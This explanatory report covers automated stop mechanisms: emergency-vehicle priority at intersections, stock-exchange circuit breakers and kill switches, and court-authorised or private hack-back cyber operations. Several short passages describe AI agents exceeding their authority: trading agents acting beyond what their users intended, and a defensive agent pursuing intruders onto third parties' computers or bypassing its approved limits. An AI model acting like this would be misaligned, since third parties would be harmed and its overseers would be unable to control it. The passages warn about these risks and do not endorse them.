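The rule also does not settle conflicts between the other cars. If the car from the west turned right, it would no longer conflict with the ambulance, so it could proceed. But it would turn into the lane that the car from the north is about to use, and the rule, as published, lets both go. A separate safety program would then have to prevent a collision, which it does by slowing the later car to 2 metres per second when two conflicting cars reach the same part of the intersection.

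The two designs also differ in how they handle a missing reply. Under Dresner and Stone's protocol, a car that receives no reply stays out of the intersection. In Lakas and colleagues' simulations, every nearby approach would have received permission to proceed if the language model had failed to answer within 30 seconds. The model always answered in time in their tests, but this is a risky default for a system that decides who must stop.

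### What the simulations found

Lakas and colleagues simulated a single four-way intersection for an hour at three levels of traffic, with 20 emergency vehicles an hour, and repeated each run three times. They compared their system with a reservation system, a system that advises drivers on speed, and two kinds of traffic lights. They also measured how often emergency vehicles and buses got through within a set delay for their type.

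| Traffic, as a share of capacity | Average delay, *LIDSA* | Average delay, fixed-cycle lights | Priority vehicles on time, *LIDSA* | Priority vehicles on time, best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24% | 10.5 s | 25.1 s | 56.8% | 56.8% |
| 63% | 22.2 s | 203.7 s | 51.0% | 15.7% |
| 94% | 261.7 s | 360.4 s | 8.3% | 8.4% |

Priority vehicles benefited most in medium traffic. When the road was nearly full, more than nine in ten were late under every system, probably because right of way at the intersection hardly helps an ambulance stuck in a queue on the way there. The figures include buses, which get a weaker form of priority, so they don't isolate the effect of the emergency rule. Lakas and colleagues also didn't compare the rule with stopping everyone, so the advantage in the example above is inferred from geometry, not measured.

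Other simulations suggest that helping ambulances need not delay other drivers much. Lu (2018), in *Safe and Efficient Intersection Control of Connected and Autonomous Intersection Traffic*, searched for the order of vehicles that would get an emergency vehicle through soonest with the least delay to others. This cut emergency travel times significantly in light and medium traffic, without noticeably slowing ordinary vehicles. In *Facilitating Emergency Vehicle Passage in Congested Urban Areas* (2025), a dissertation on coordinating traffic with machine learning, travel times fell by 42.6% for emergency vehicles and 23.5% for other vehicles. The dissertation also describes a method in which cars move aside together to open a lane. This method cut emergency travel times by up to 40%, and worked better when more of the cars were automated.

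### California's geofencing directives

None of these designs helps much when a driverless car is in the way at a fire. In December 2025, a power outage in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights, and some driverless taxis stopped in the street and held up traffic.

California now lets local emergency officials clear automated vehicles from an area. According to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), the state approved the rules, which implement a state law called AB 1777, on April 28, 2026. Some took effect at once, and others take effect in stages. An official can send manufacturers an electronic "geofencing directive" that marks an area as closed. Within two minutes of receiving it, manufacturers must direct any of their vehicles inside the area to leave, and no others may enter until the incident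 is over.

The officials have the authority to order this but can't move the cars themselves, so they depend on the manufacturers. If vehicles violate a directive, the California DMV may restrict or suspend the manufacturer's permit. It can also limit the size of a manufacturer's fleet and where, how fast and in what weather its vehicles drive. For a company whose business is driverless taxis, losing the permit would be far more serious than a traffic fine.

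Two minutes is fast enough for a fire that lasts an hour, but too slow to clear the way for an approaching ambulance, which travels about 1.7 kilometres in that time at 50 km/h. The limit also covers only the manufacturer's instruction to the cars, which then need more time to drive out. A car that has broken down, or whose software can't handle the situation, may not be able to leave at all. For such cases, the California DMV requires manufacturers to answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds and to give them access to a manual override.

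A directive affects many more people than an ambulance at an intersection does, because it can divert every automated vehicle in an area, including those carrying passengers to destinations there. A forged directive could do the same, so manufacturers need a reliable way to check who sent each one. The DMV's announcement doesn't specify how they should do this.

### False claims of priority

An ambulance's claim to priority also needs checking. Some emergency vehicles can already preempt traffic signals, for example with a transmitter that turns the light green. Other drivers have a motive to do the same, and in 2005 the US Congress made it a crime to use such a transmitter without authorisation.

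In Dresner and Stone's simulations, an emergency vehicle identifies itself by setting a single yes-or-no field in its request, which any car could also do. If one vehicle in every thousand is a real emergency vehicle, two cheats among the other 999 would make two thirds of the claims false. If enough drivers cheated, every lane would contain a supposed emergency vehicle. The intersection manager would then grant reservations to all lanes, as it does when there is no emergency, and a real ambulance would gain nothing.

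Dresner and Stone suggest replacing the field with a secret key, or with a challenge that only a real emergency vehicle can answer. If all ambulances shared one key, a thief who extracted it from one could impersonate any of them. Giving each vehicle its own private key is safer. The intersection sends a random number, the vehicle signs it with its key, and the intersection checks the signature. An eavesdropper can't reuse a recorded signature, because the intersection sends a different number each time.

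The intersection also has to verify which vehicle the key belongs to. A public authority can issue each vehicle a digital certificate, a signed statement that links the key to the vehicle and lists what the vehicle may claim. An ordinary car could then prove its identity and reserve a place, but the intersection would reject any claim that it was an ambulance. If someone stole an ambulance, the authority could revoke its certificate, but only intersections that had received the revocation would reject it.

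A certificate proves that a vehicle is an ambulance, but not that it is responding to an emergency. Dresner and Stone intend priority only for vehicles with their lights flashing and sirens on, but the crew controls both. A crew that claimed priority to get home sooner would pass every check at the intersection, and only comparing the claim with the dispatcher's records would reveal the misuse.

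## Exchanges that halt trading algorithms

Drivers who give way to an ambulance can usually see why. A halt on a stock exchange stops thousands of trading programs at once, most of them blameless, and often nobody knows yet what moved the price. Exchanges can justify this partly because they publish the rule in advance and everyone who trades there has accepted it. US markets use three stops:

| Stop | Whom it stops | Trigger | Duration |
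|---|---|---|---|
| Market-wide halt | Everyone trading US stocks | The S&P 500 share index falls 7%, 13% or 20% below the previous day's close | 15 minutes at 7% or 13%, the rest of the day at 20% |
| Single-stock pause | Everyone trading that stock | The price stays at the edge of its permitted range for 15 seconds | Five minutes or more |
| Kill switch | One firm | A preset limit, or a decision by the firm, its broker or an exchange | Until someone restores access |

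The market-wide halt and the single-stock pause are circuit breakers, rules that halt activity automatically at a preset threshold. Exchanges adopted the market-wide version after the crash of October 1987. *Stock Market Circuit Breakers*, an investor guide from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator, lists the current thresholds as falls of 7%, 13% and 20% in the S&P 500 from the previous day's close. The 7% and 13% halts can each happen only once a day, so after a 7% halt, trading doesn't stop again until the index is down 13%. After 3:25 p.m., only the 20% threshold applies.

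### Pausing a single stock

In the "Flash Crash" of May 6, 2010, some shares lost nearly all their value within minutes and then recovered. Exchanges responded with a mechanism called limit up-limit down. According to the LULD Plan, the agreement among exchanges that governs it, the mechanism works as follows:

1. Two data processors average the prices of a stock's trades over the past five minutes to get a reference price. After 30 seconds they update it, but only if the new average differs by at least 1%.
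2. They set a price band on each side of the reference price. For stocks above $3, the bands are 5% away for large companies and many funds, and 10% away for most others. Cheaper stocks have wider bands, and many bands double in the last 25 minutes of the day.
3. Nobody may trade outside the bands. If the lowest price at which anyone offers to sell falls to the lower band, or the highest bid rises to the upper band, the stock enters a "limit state".
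4. If traders fill or cancel all the orders at the band within 15 seconds, trading continues. Otherwise, the exchange that lists the stock pauses trading in it on every exchange for five minutes, and may extend the pause.
5. The listing exchange reopens the stock with an auction. If the pause falls in the last ten minutes of the day, it holds a closing auction instead.

Suppose a program starts dumping shares of a large company at 11:00:

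| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:00:00 | The reference price is $25.00, so the bands are $23.75 and $26.25. |
| 11:00:30 | The price has dropped to $24.40, but the five-minute average is still $24.88. That is less than 1% below the reference price, so the bands stay where they are. |
| 11:00:45 | The lowest offer reaches $23.75, and the limit state begins. |
| 11:01:00 | Sellers still have unsold shares on offer at $23.75, so the listing exchange pauses trading. |
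| 11:06:00 | An auction reopens the stock at $24.40, and the new bands are $23.18 and $25.62. |

If the price had fallen the same 5% over an hour, the reference price would have fallen with it and the exchange would not have halted trading.

The trigger depends only on price, so the exchange doesn't have to decide whether the program is faulty or its owner has heard bad news, but everyone who wants to trade that stock has to wait. Most limit states end without a pause. The LULD Plan's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026) lists 97,195 limit states and 10,763 pauses that year, or about 11 pauses per 100 limit states and an average of about 43 pauses per trading day.

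### Who may stop one firm

Pausing one stock doesn't stop a faulty program from trading others, so someone has to block the firm's orders. In the US, this duty falls mainly on brokers, since other traders reach the exchanges through them. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settled enforcement order, Rule 15c3-5 requires a broker to have controls designed to block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits, or that look erroneous or duplicated. The controls must cover customers' orders as well as the broker's own, so a broker has both the authority and the duty to stop someone else's program. The broker's chief executive must certify the controls every year.

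The rule doesn't let a trading firm stop a competitor. Other stops depend on consent. One example involves clearing firms, which settle trades for other firms and can lose money if one of them fails. The SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; NYSE Arca, Inc.; Notice of Filing and Immediate Effectiveness* (2026) describes a rule change that lets a clearing firm block a trading firm's overnight orders on the NYSE Arca exchange, but only if the trading firm has designated it to set such controls.

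The EU's MiFID II rules, which took effect in 2018, put duties on both trading firms and exchanges. A firm that trades by algorithm must be able to cancel all its outstanding orders on every exchange at once, and its monitoring must raise an alert within five seconds of a problem. A firm that gives clients direct access to an exchange must also be able to block their orders. The exchange needs its own kill switch for when a firm can't cancel its orders itself, when duplicate orders have appeared by mistake, or when the exchange or a regulator has suspended the firm. Exchanges must also be able to halt trading after a large price move. An amendment that EU countries had to apply from September 2025 extends this requirement to emergencies.

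### Knight Capital

Rule 15c3-5 was already in force on August 1, 2012, when a program at Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of US share trading, malfunctioned for 45 minutes. Knight had been installing new code on the eight servers that sent its orders to exchanges, and a technician missed one. That server still held a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and some of the day's orders activated it. The function was meant to stop once it had filled a customer's order, but in 2005 Knight had moved the part that counted shares and never retested the function.

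While handling 212 customer orders, the servers sent millions of orders to exchanges and made more than four million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold another $3.15 billion of shares that it would have to buy back. It lost more than $460 million.

Knight could have disconnected the servers at any time. The SEC found several reasons why it didn't:

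- Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the old function. Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them.
- The account that collected the unwanted shares had a limit of $2 million, but Knight hadn't linked it to anything that could block orders.
- Senior staff saw large positions building up at the open. Their monitoring tool raised no alarms, didn't display the limits and lagged when trading was heavy. The account also mixed shares from several sources, so staff couldn't quickly tell where these came from.
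- No procedure told staff when to disconnect a faulty system, so they tried to repair it while it was trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which activated the old function on those too.

Knight had the ability and the authority to stop its own system, but no preset condition for doing so. Losses averaged about $10 million a minute. Even if disconnecting the servers had cost $2 million in lost business, doing so would have been justified under the threshold formula at less than a 0.5% chance that something was badly wrong.

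Other firms also had a stake in that decision. In 37 stocks, Knight made more than half of all trades and the price moved by over 10%, so other traders bought and sold at distorted prices. Knight later paid $12 million to settle the SEC's first case under the rule (SEC, 2013). After the incident, US exchanges began to offer kill switches that cancel a firm's orders and block new ones.

### Hundreds of pauses in one morning

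Too many stops can also do damage. On August 24, 2015, US shares opened sharply lower after a fall in China. SEC staff later counted 1,278 trading pauses in 471 stocks and funds that day, mostly in exchange-traded funds, which hold a basket of shares and trade like a single stock.

Trading firms normally keep a fund's price close to the value of its shares by buying whichever is cheaper and selling the other. That morning, many of the underlying shares had paused or not yet opened, so the firms couldn't tell what the funds were worth. They also risked buying a fund and then being unable to sell the shares against it. Many firms stopped trading or offered very low prices. Two large funds both held the shares of the S&P 500, yet one fell by as much as 8% and the other by as much as 26%. Some funds reopened at a poor price, the new bands were centred on that price, and the funds soon paused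 again.

NYSE Arca, where many of these funds are listed, proposed changes to its reopening auctions, including giving traders more information beforehand (Federal Register, 2016). If buyers and sellers can't agree within set price limits, the exchange now extends the pause and widens the limits in steps, where previously it might have reopened the fund at an extreme price. A longer pause can therefore be better than a short one if it prevents several more pauses.

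### China's four days

China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker at the start of 2016. A 5% fall in the CSI 300 index halted trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall closed the market for the day. On January 4, the first trading day, the index fell 5%, and its losses reached 7% within minutes of trading resuming. On January 7 it fell 5% soon after the open, and the market closed for the day about two minutes after trading resumed. The regulator suspended the rule that evening, after four trading days, and partly blamed a "magnet effect", the tendency of a price to move towards a threshold because traders know it is there.

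The suspension doesn't prove the regulator right. The index rose the next day, but it fell by about 5% on January 11 without any circuit breaker. People also had other reasons to sell in early January, because China's currency was weakening and a ban on share sales by large investors was about to expire.

### Why a threshold might attract prices

Avanidhar Subrahmanyam gave a simple version of the argument in 1994. Traders who must sell today will sell early if they fear a halt will prevent them from selling later. If enough traders do this, they cause the price fall that triggers the halt. A trader who would profit from a halt might even deliberately push the price to the level that triggers it.

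*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, by Hui Chen, Anton Petukhov, Jiang Wang and Hao Xing (2024), derives a similar result without assuming that anyone has to sell. In their model, optimists and pessimists disagree about how much a stock will pay out at the end of the day. The optimists borrow from the pessimists to buy more stock than they could otherwise afford. They can do this safely because they can sell some of it whenever the price falls. While trading is open, the price *S* is an average of the two groups' valuations, weighted by wealth:

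1/*S* = *w*/*A* + (1 − *w*)/*B*

Here, *A* is what the stock would be worth if everyone were an optimist, *B* is what it would be worth if everyone were a pessimist, and *w* is the optimists' share of all wealth. If *A* is $100, *B* is $90 and the optimists have 90% of the wealth, the price is about $98.90.

If a rule closes the market for the rest of the day once the price falls to $90, the optimists can't sell during the closure, and a further fall in the stock's value could leave them unable to repay their loans. They therefore want to repay in full before the market closes, so they must sell stock to the pessimists, who will hold that much only at their own valuation of $90. In the example, that is also the threshold, so the market closes at $90, although the price would have been $98.90 without the rule.

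Investors foresee this, so the price falls and becomes more volatile before it reaches the threshold, which makes a halt more likely. The effect is strongest when the pessimists hold little of the wealth, because they would barely affect the price on a normal day but set it when the market closes.

The model assumes that trading stops for the rest of the day and that the risk is so severe that nobody will hold any debt through the closure. That is closer to China's 7% rule and the US 20% rule than to a five-minute pause, because few borrowers would have to repay their loans to get through a pause that short.

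### The evidence

A magnet effect is hard to test for because something other than the threshold has usually moved prices close to it. If the market has already fallen 6% on bad news, a further 1% fall doesn't show that the threshold caused it.

Michael Goldstein and Kenneth Kavajecz (2004) studied October 27, 1997, when the US market-wide circuit breaker stopped trading for the first time. They found that traders hurried to trade as the halt approached, which fits the magnet effect. In Taiwan, where shares have daily price limits, David Cho and colleagues (2003) found that prices rose faster as they neared the upper limit, but found only weak evidence that they fell faster near the lower limit. David Abad and Roberto Pascual (2007) found no magnet effect in Spain, where a stock that reaches its limit goes into a short auction. Spanish traders had less reason to hurry because they could expect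 to trade again within minutes.

The distance between thresholds may matter too. In 1997, US trading halted after a fall of about 4.5%. Within half an hour of resuming, the market reached the second threshold, a fall of about 7%, and closed for the day. China's thresholds were only two percentage points apart, at 5% and 7%, so a trader who had just sat through the first halt could reasonably fear being unable to sell after the second.

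US thresholds are now farther apart. In March 2020, as the coronavirus spread, the 7% halt stopped trading on March 9, 12, 16 and 18. The first three halts came within six minutes of the open, so traders had little time to react to an approaching threshold. The market never reached the 13% threshold, although it closed 12% down on March 16. A working group of exchanges and trading firms concluded in 2021 that the halts had calmed the market without causing harm. But its members had helped design the system, and nobody can know how those four days would have gone without the halts. The SEC made the rules permanent in *Self-Regulatory Organizations; New York Stock Exchange LLC; Notice of Filing* (2022).

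### The case for halts

Bruce Greenwald and Jeremy Stein (1991) argued that in a crash, potential buyers may stay away because they can't tell what price they will pay when their order goes through. On their account, a halt brings in these buyers because it gives them time to see how many shares are for sale, and an auction then lets them name a price.

The Flash Crash offers some support for letting exchange software halt trading algorithms. At 2:45 p.m. on May 6, 2010, after a large automated sell order had helped push down the price of a futures contract on the S&P 500, the exchange's software paused trading in that contract for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price stabilised and then began to recover. Five seconds is long enough for trading programs to cancel orders and submit new ones, though too short for most people to reconsider.

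Nikolaus Hautsch and Akos Horvath (2019) found that single-stock pauses on Nasdaq tended to interrupt price trends and helped traders find a price that reflected the available information. But afterwards volatility rose and the gap between buying and selling prices widened, which makes trading more expensive. These results support short pauses against runaway prices better than they support closing a market for the day, which gives traders much stronger reasons to leave early.

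### Checking and correcting a halt

Anyone with market data can check whether a stock's price reached its band or the index fell 7%, so an automatic halt is easier to review than Google's suspension of Railway, where affected customers had no published threshold to check. A kill switch is harder for outsiders to assess because the firm's limits are usually private.

Exchanges can also cancel trades that they judge "clearly erroneous". After Knight's 45 minutes of faulty trading, the New York Stock Exchange cancelled trades in only six stocks, those whose prices had moved by at least 30%, and Knight had to bear its losses in the others. Cancelling a trade protects one side at the expense of the other. For example, someone who bought shares cheaply and has already sold them elsewhere has to find replacements. Price bands reduce this problem by preventing extreme trades. NYSE Arca's 2016 proposal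 also ruled out reviewing trades in reopening auctions as clearly erroneous, so that bidders could rely on the result. However, according to a 2026 notice on govinfo, the US government's publications site, exchanges may cancel trades that take place after the official start of a regulatory halt.

To find out who caused a price move, regulators must trace orders across many exchanges and brokers. US agencies took almost five months to publish their full report on the Flash Crash. In 2012, the SEC ordered exchanges to build a shared record called the Consolidated Audit Trail. It was fully running by July 2024 and recorded 154 trillion events that year, according to the SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026). The SEC has since allowed the exchanges to remove names, addresses and birth years for privacy, so regulators must use another system to identify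 the investor behind an order.

The record has been expensive and controversial. The SEC had estimated it would cost about $56 million a year, but the 2025 budget exceeded $248 million, and the 2026 budget is about $156 million. In July 2025, a federal appeals court struck down the way the SEC had divided the cost but left the system in place (Sidley, *Eleventh Circuit Vacates SEC’s 2023 Funding Order for the Consolidated Audit Trail*, 2025). The SEC approved a revised plan in March 2026, and an industry association and the trading firm Citadel Securities then brought a new challenge in the same court.

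In November 2026, the SEC proposed taking over the system from the 29 exchanges and associations that run it. Congress would pay for it, and public comments are due by January 25, 2027, according to Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026). The exchanges currently have a conflict of interest because they run the record that regulators would use to check their halts. The proposal would end that conflict, but it would also make the record depend on annual funding decisions by Congress.

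### Overnight trading and AI agents

Major US exchanges scheduled overnight trading to begin at 9 p.m. on December 6, 2026, which would keep them open 23 hours a day, five days a week. ABC News' *US stock markets to launch overnight trading late Sunday* (2026) reported that overnight trades, until then possible only through some brokers and private venues, made up 0.8% of volume in the second quarter. With so few traders, one large order can move a price a long way.

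The overnight rules therefore limit prices but don't pause trading automatically. Under the SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026), each stock has two starting prices, its official close and its last sale as of 7:45 p.m. The price bands stay fixed all night and are generally set 20% below the lower starting price and 20% above the higher one. If a stock closed at $50 and dropped to $46 by 7:45 after bad news, it could trade between $36.80 and $60.

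During the overnight session, traders can keep trading within the price bands after the price reaches one. The listing exchange may halt the stock, for example if orders keep arriving outside the bands, but the halt lasts at least until the session ends at 4 a.m. because, according to the SEC, more buyers and sellers are likely to be present later. A mistaken halt at 10 p.m. would last at least six hours, compared with perhaps five minutes for a mistaken pause at noon. The 15-minute market-wide halts don't operate at night.

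These limits apply whether a person, a conventional algorithm or an AI agent sent the order. Under Rule 15c3-5, a broker must apply the same controls to a customer who trades through an AI agent. FINRA, which oversees US brokers, warned in its 2026 oversight report that AI agents may act beyond what their users intended and that their multi-step reasoning can be hard to trace. An audit trail of an agent's orders does not explain why the agent placed them.

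Some people have proposed similar circuit breakers for AI agents outside finance. In markets, controls on each firm can miss a problem that many firms share. If a thousand customers use agents built on the same model, and all the agents sell in response to a false news story, each may stay within its broker's limits. Only the price bands or a market-wide halt would then stop them, and either would also stop everyone else.

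## Automated cyber-defence that reaches into other people's machines

Trading firms accept an exchange's halts when they sign up to trade there. A company under attack has no such agreement with the owner of the computer the attack comes from. That owner is often another victim, whose machine a hacker has taken over. How much authority a defender needs depends on how far the defence reaches:

| Defensive action | Where it takes effect | Who can authorise it |
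|---|---|---|
| Blocking traffic at the edge of the network | The defender's own equipment | The defender |
| Misleading an intruder, for example with decoy files | The defender's own system | The defender |
| Having a provider cut the attacker off | The provider's equipment | The provider or a court |
| Deleting or disabling software on the attacking machine | A machine that belongs to someone else | Its owner or, in some countries, a court or government body |

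In *Cyber Offense*, Raghavan, Engelking and Tang (2026) give US companies the rule of thumb that what they do within their own network is generally legal, while anything that reaches beyond it carries legal risk. For example, staff who notice a fraudster can set up a fake website, wait for the fraudster to log in and record everything the site receives.

The rule is harder to apply to files that leave the defender's network. A canary token is hidden in a file and alerts the defender when someone opens the file. Using one is legal on the defender's own network. But if a thief copies the file and the token keeps reporting from the thief's computer, the defender, despite doing nothing new, may be breaking US anti-hacking law.

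A provider can cut off an attacker who depends on its services, much as Google cut off Railway. If it won't act on request, a court can order it to. Microsoft and the FBI used this approach in 2013 against a network of hijacked computers that had stolen more than $500 million from financial institutions. In 2020 Microsoft obtained an emergency court order and disabled the internet addresses of servers that controlled the Trickbot malware. In 2026 Google used court-authorised takedowns to remove dozens of domain names belonging to IPIDEA, a network that routes traffic through home internet connections. In such cases a judge considers the evidence first, and the defender doesn't have to access the infected machines.

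A defender's authority is contested when it acts on someone else's machine. The owner hasn't agreed to it, the defender rarely has time to ask, and the owner bears the damage if something goes wrong. Automation also makes it easier to do this by accident. Raghavan and colleagues describe a company's defensive AI agent with standing permission to act against intruders. If the agent pursues an intruder onto a third party's computers, the company may be liable even though no employee decided to enter them.

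### A worm sent to remove a worm

A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another. In August 2003, a worm called Blaster spread through a flaw in Windows. Nineteen research universities later reported spending an average of about $300,000 each to recover from Blaster and its variants. About a week after Blaster appeared, someone released a second worm, Welchia, which spread through the same flaw. According to OODA Loop, Welchia tried to delete Blaster, install Microsoft's patch and restart the computer.

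All of this might have helped a single infected computer, but Time's *Attack Of The World Wide Worms* explains that the traffic brought networks down when too many of their computers downloaded the patch at once. Welchia got into Air Canada's network and the intranet of the US Navy and Marine Corps, where it nearly halted web services on 50,000 PCs, according to Route Fifty's *Welchia worm slows Navy's net to a crawl* (2003). According to one press report, three quarters of the intranet was unusable, but a Navy spokeswoman told IT World Canada that the worm had affected only the unclassified part and that the network had not gone offline.

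Blaster had spared the Navy's network, so Welchia had little or nothing to remove there, and each restart of a healthy computer was a false stop. The Navy hadn't installed the patch yet because earlier patches had caused problems. It was testing this one and was about to install it that week. Welchia's author had no way to know this, had no authority over the machines, gave their owners no notice and couldn't slow the worm once it was spreading. The computer scientist Nicholas Weaver (2003), in *msblast.d and a review of defensive worms*, wrote that the Navy's experience should be the "final nail in the coffin" for the idea of defensive worms.

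### Removals with a warrant

The FBI has since removed malicious software from other people's computers in a more controlled way. It chooses the machines itself, and a judge authorises the operation. Since 2016, one federal judge has been able to issue a warrant covering hacked computers in many parts of the country.

In early 2021, hackers exploited flaws in Microsoft Exchange, a program that companies use to run their email, and left behind "web shells", small files that let them return later. Hunton's *Court Authorizes FBI to Remove Web Shells from Compromised Microsoft Exchange Servers* reports that owners removed thousands of web shells but hundreds remained. The FBI copied these as evidence and then had each server delete its web shell and nothing else. TechTarget's *FBI removes web shells from infected Exchange servers* reports that the FBI did this without telling the owners or getting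 their consent. It tried to contact them afterwards, according to Sharma's *FBI acts to remove backdoors from hacked Microsoft Exchange servers*. Because the operation was so narrow, some danger remained, and the Justice Department warned that owners might still need to patch the flaws and expel the hackers from their networks.

A later operation targeted PlugX, malware that a hacking group backed by the Chinese government had installed on thousands of Windows computers. In September 2023, the French security company Sekoia found a server that controlled the malware, and French police had taken over the server by July 2024, according to Courthouse News. The authorities could then use PlugX's own commands to make it delete itself.

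In the US, the FBI obtained nine warrants, the first in August 2024, and removed PlugX malware from about 4,258 computers and networks before the last warrant expired on January 3, 2025. It had tested the commands beforehand and, according to the Justice Department, found that they didn't affect the computers' legitimate functions or collect any content. The FBI notified owners through their internet providers, but The Record reported that officials were allowed to delay public disclosure until January. Some owners may therefore have waited up to five months to learn that the FBI had changed their computers. A parallel effort in ten other countries sent 59,475 removal commands to 5,539 internet addresses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese PlugX Malware Deleted in Global Law Enforcement Operation*.

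Some of these operations interrupt a function without deleting anything the owner might want. In 2024 the FBI deleted stolen and malicious files from home and office routers that Russian military intelligence was using for espionage, and changed the routers' firewall settings to block remote management. The change would also have blocked owners who managed their routers remotely, but the Justice Department described it as reversible and intended it to last only until owners regained control.

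In each case the warrant took the place of the owner's consent. That is a much better basis than Welchia's author had, but the judge normally hears only from the government before issuing the warrant, and the evidence that the PlugX commands did no harm comes mainly from the FBI's own tests.

### Should companies be allowed to strike back?

Warrants take time to prepare, and companies often see an attack before the government does. Raghavan and colleagues imagine an email company that has mapped a ransomware gang's servers and found a flaw that would let it send victims the keys to their locked files. Using the flaw would help the victims at once, but the company's employees could go to prison. Aspen Digital's *Understanding Offensive Cyber Action* puts the average ransom payment at $2 million and says the attackers face almost no punishment because the countries they work from encourage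 or ignore them. In 2017 and again in 2019, members of Congress introduced a bill to let victims hack back, but it never got past committee.

One objection is that the victim may strike the wrong party, because attackers rarely connect directly. If an investigator had to trace an attack back through three links and got each one right 90% of the time, a company acting on the findings would hit the wrong target about 27% of the time (1 − 0.9³). Real investigators may do worse. eSecurity Planet's *President Trump Signs Memo Expanding Private Sector Role in Offensive Cyber Operations* quotes Nick Carr of Microsoft as saying that people are "regularly and willingly wrong on pretty important incidents".

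Supporters can reply that a defender doesn't always need to know who the attacker is. The FBI only had to establish that an Exchange server contained a web shell, not who had put it there. This is a good answer when the aim is to remove malware, but not when it is to retaliate, because retaliation is aimed at particular people.

Removing malware usually means acting on an innocent person's machine. Criminals hide in real companies' networks, take over smart home devices and rent cloud servers with stolen credit cards. A cloud server may share its hardware with other customers' servers, so disabling one can affect the rest. A defender may not be able to tell from outside that a hijacked computer is running something important, such as a hospital's booking system.

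Supporters of intervention reply that leaving the machine alone also harms innocent people, because it goes on attacking others, and that a narrow command can remove the malware without damaging anything else. The FBI's operations support this, but the FBI had time to prepare, while a company trying to stop an attack in progress might have only minutes. The first US warrant came eleven months after Sekoia discovered the PlugX server.

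Striking back can also provoke a bigger attack. Aspen Digital's *So You Want to Hack Back* describes a cycle in which each side answers the other's countermeasures with its own, believing it is defending itself. Automated defences could escalate a conflict this way without anyone deciding to. There is some evidence that attackers retaliate. When the FBI and its partners disrupted a network run by the Chinese hacking group Flax Typhoon, the hackers flooded them with traffic and stopped only when they realised they were attacking the FBI. Raghavan and colleagues note that a private company's identity wouldn't protect it in the same way.

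Supporters answer that criminals already attack without provocation and that restraint hasn't deterred them. That is a fair point about gangs who want money and will move on to easier victims, but it is weaker when a gang works with a government, which may have other reasons to respond and far greater means to do so.

These replies make a reasonable case for narrow removals that someone independent has approved, but a much weaker case for letting a company strike back during an attack, when doing so would be most useful to it.

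### US law and the 2026 programme

The main US anti-hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, forbids accessing a computer without authorisation or deliberately damaging it, and makes no exception for victims of hacking. Anyone who suffers a loss from a violation can sue, including the owner of a machine hit by mistake. A 2015 law on sharing information about cyberattacks confirms that companies may defend their own systems, but excludes operations against an attacker's systems. *On Hacking Back* (Schneier, 2025) quotes a legal analysis that describes a grey area between the two and that advises companies to act there only with government oversight or authorisation.

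In August 2026 President Trump ordered the creation of a programme to provide such authorisation. Under the White House's *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026), vetted US companies may spy on and disrupt the computer systems of foreign criminal groups on the government's behalf. The main safeguards are:

- Two directors, one from the Justice Department and one from the Department of Homeland Security, must review every operation and approve it in writing.
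- They may not approve an operation that is likely to kill or seriously injure someone, or that would amount to a use of force under international law.
- If a company exceeds the approved limits, for example by hitting a computer in the US, it must stop, limit the effects and report what happened.
- The departments may require each company to post a bond of at least $1 million, which it forfeits if it breaks its contract.

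These rules answer some of the earlier objections better than others. A second opinion should catch some attribution errors. But under the memorandum, officials must assume that a criminal group is not part of a foreign government unless clear intelligence shows that it is, so operations go ahead in doubtful cases, where the risk of escalation is greatest. The memorandum's public text also doesn't require anyone to notify the owner of a hijacked foreign computer or compensate them from the forfeited bond.

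The companies' legal position is also uncertain. The anti-hacking law exempts authorised activities of law enforcement agencies, but according to Cooley's *New Federal Program Deputizes Private Companies to ‘Hack Back’* (2026), it is unclear how far the exemption covers a private company working for an agency. US approval also doesn't protect a company under the law of the country where the target computer is located.

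An AI agent would add to the risk. Contractors can't claim the government's immunity for conduct the government didn't authorise (Cooper and Chertoff, 2026, *White House Unveils Program to Authorize Private-Sector Cyber Surveillance and Disruption Operations*). An agent that bypassed its limits would be acting outside government supervision, so the company could be fully liable for the agent's actions. Crowell & Moring's *License to Hack* warns that agents could exceed those limits "at machine speed". That would leave little time for the duty to stop and report to have any effect.

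Cooper and Chertoff expect defence contractors and specialist hacking firms to take part in the programme, while victims mostly supply information about their attackers. That makes it closer to hired law enforcement than to self-defence. The programme is also unlikely to help during an attack, because every operation needs written approval and the directors must check that it doesn't interfere with other agencies' work.

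The programme may not be running yet. Its operating procedures were due by October 11, 2026, and the directors can't approve anything without them. A few days after that deadline, *US moves to staff leaders for industry-partnered offensive cyber program* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that officials were still preparing the programme and hadn't decided how to pay or protect participating firms. Bailey (2026), in *The Clear, the Muddy, and the Insoluble*, doubts that large companies will take on such poorly defined risks. Separately, a Senate committee's version of the 2027 defence bill includes a pilot that would let contractors carry out "cyber access operations" under the US military's Cyber Command (Isenberg, 2026, *Senate FY27 NDAA Opens Door to Contractor Cyber Operations*).

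### Japan's independent panel

Japan has given a similar power to the state alone. Its Active Cyber Defense Law, enacted on May 16, 2025, lets the police and the Self-Defense Forces, Japan's military, enter and disable computers used for serious cyberattacks, including computers abroad. According to Jiji Press' *Japan to Begin Active Cyber Defense Operations in Oct* (2026), they may act once they detect signs that an attack is imminent, for example by deleting harmful programs from a suspected attacker's server. In March 2026 the cabinet set October 1 as the starting date.

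To find such servers, the government may analyse communications data, such as internet addresses and the times of transmissions. *New Legislation Signals Japan’s Shift to “Active” Cyber Defense* explains that the government is not allowed to collect the content of private messages, because Japan's constitution guarantees the secrecy of communications. Critics still worry that the government will monitor communications in peacetime, when no attack is under way.

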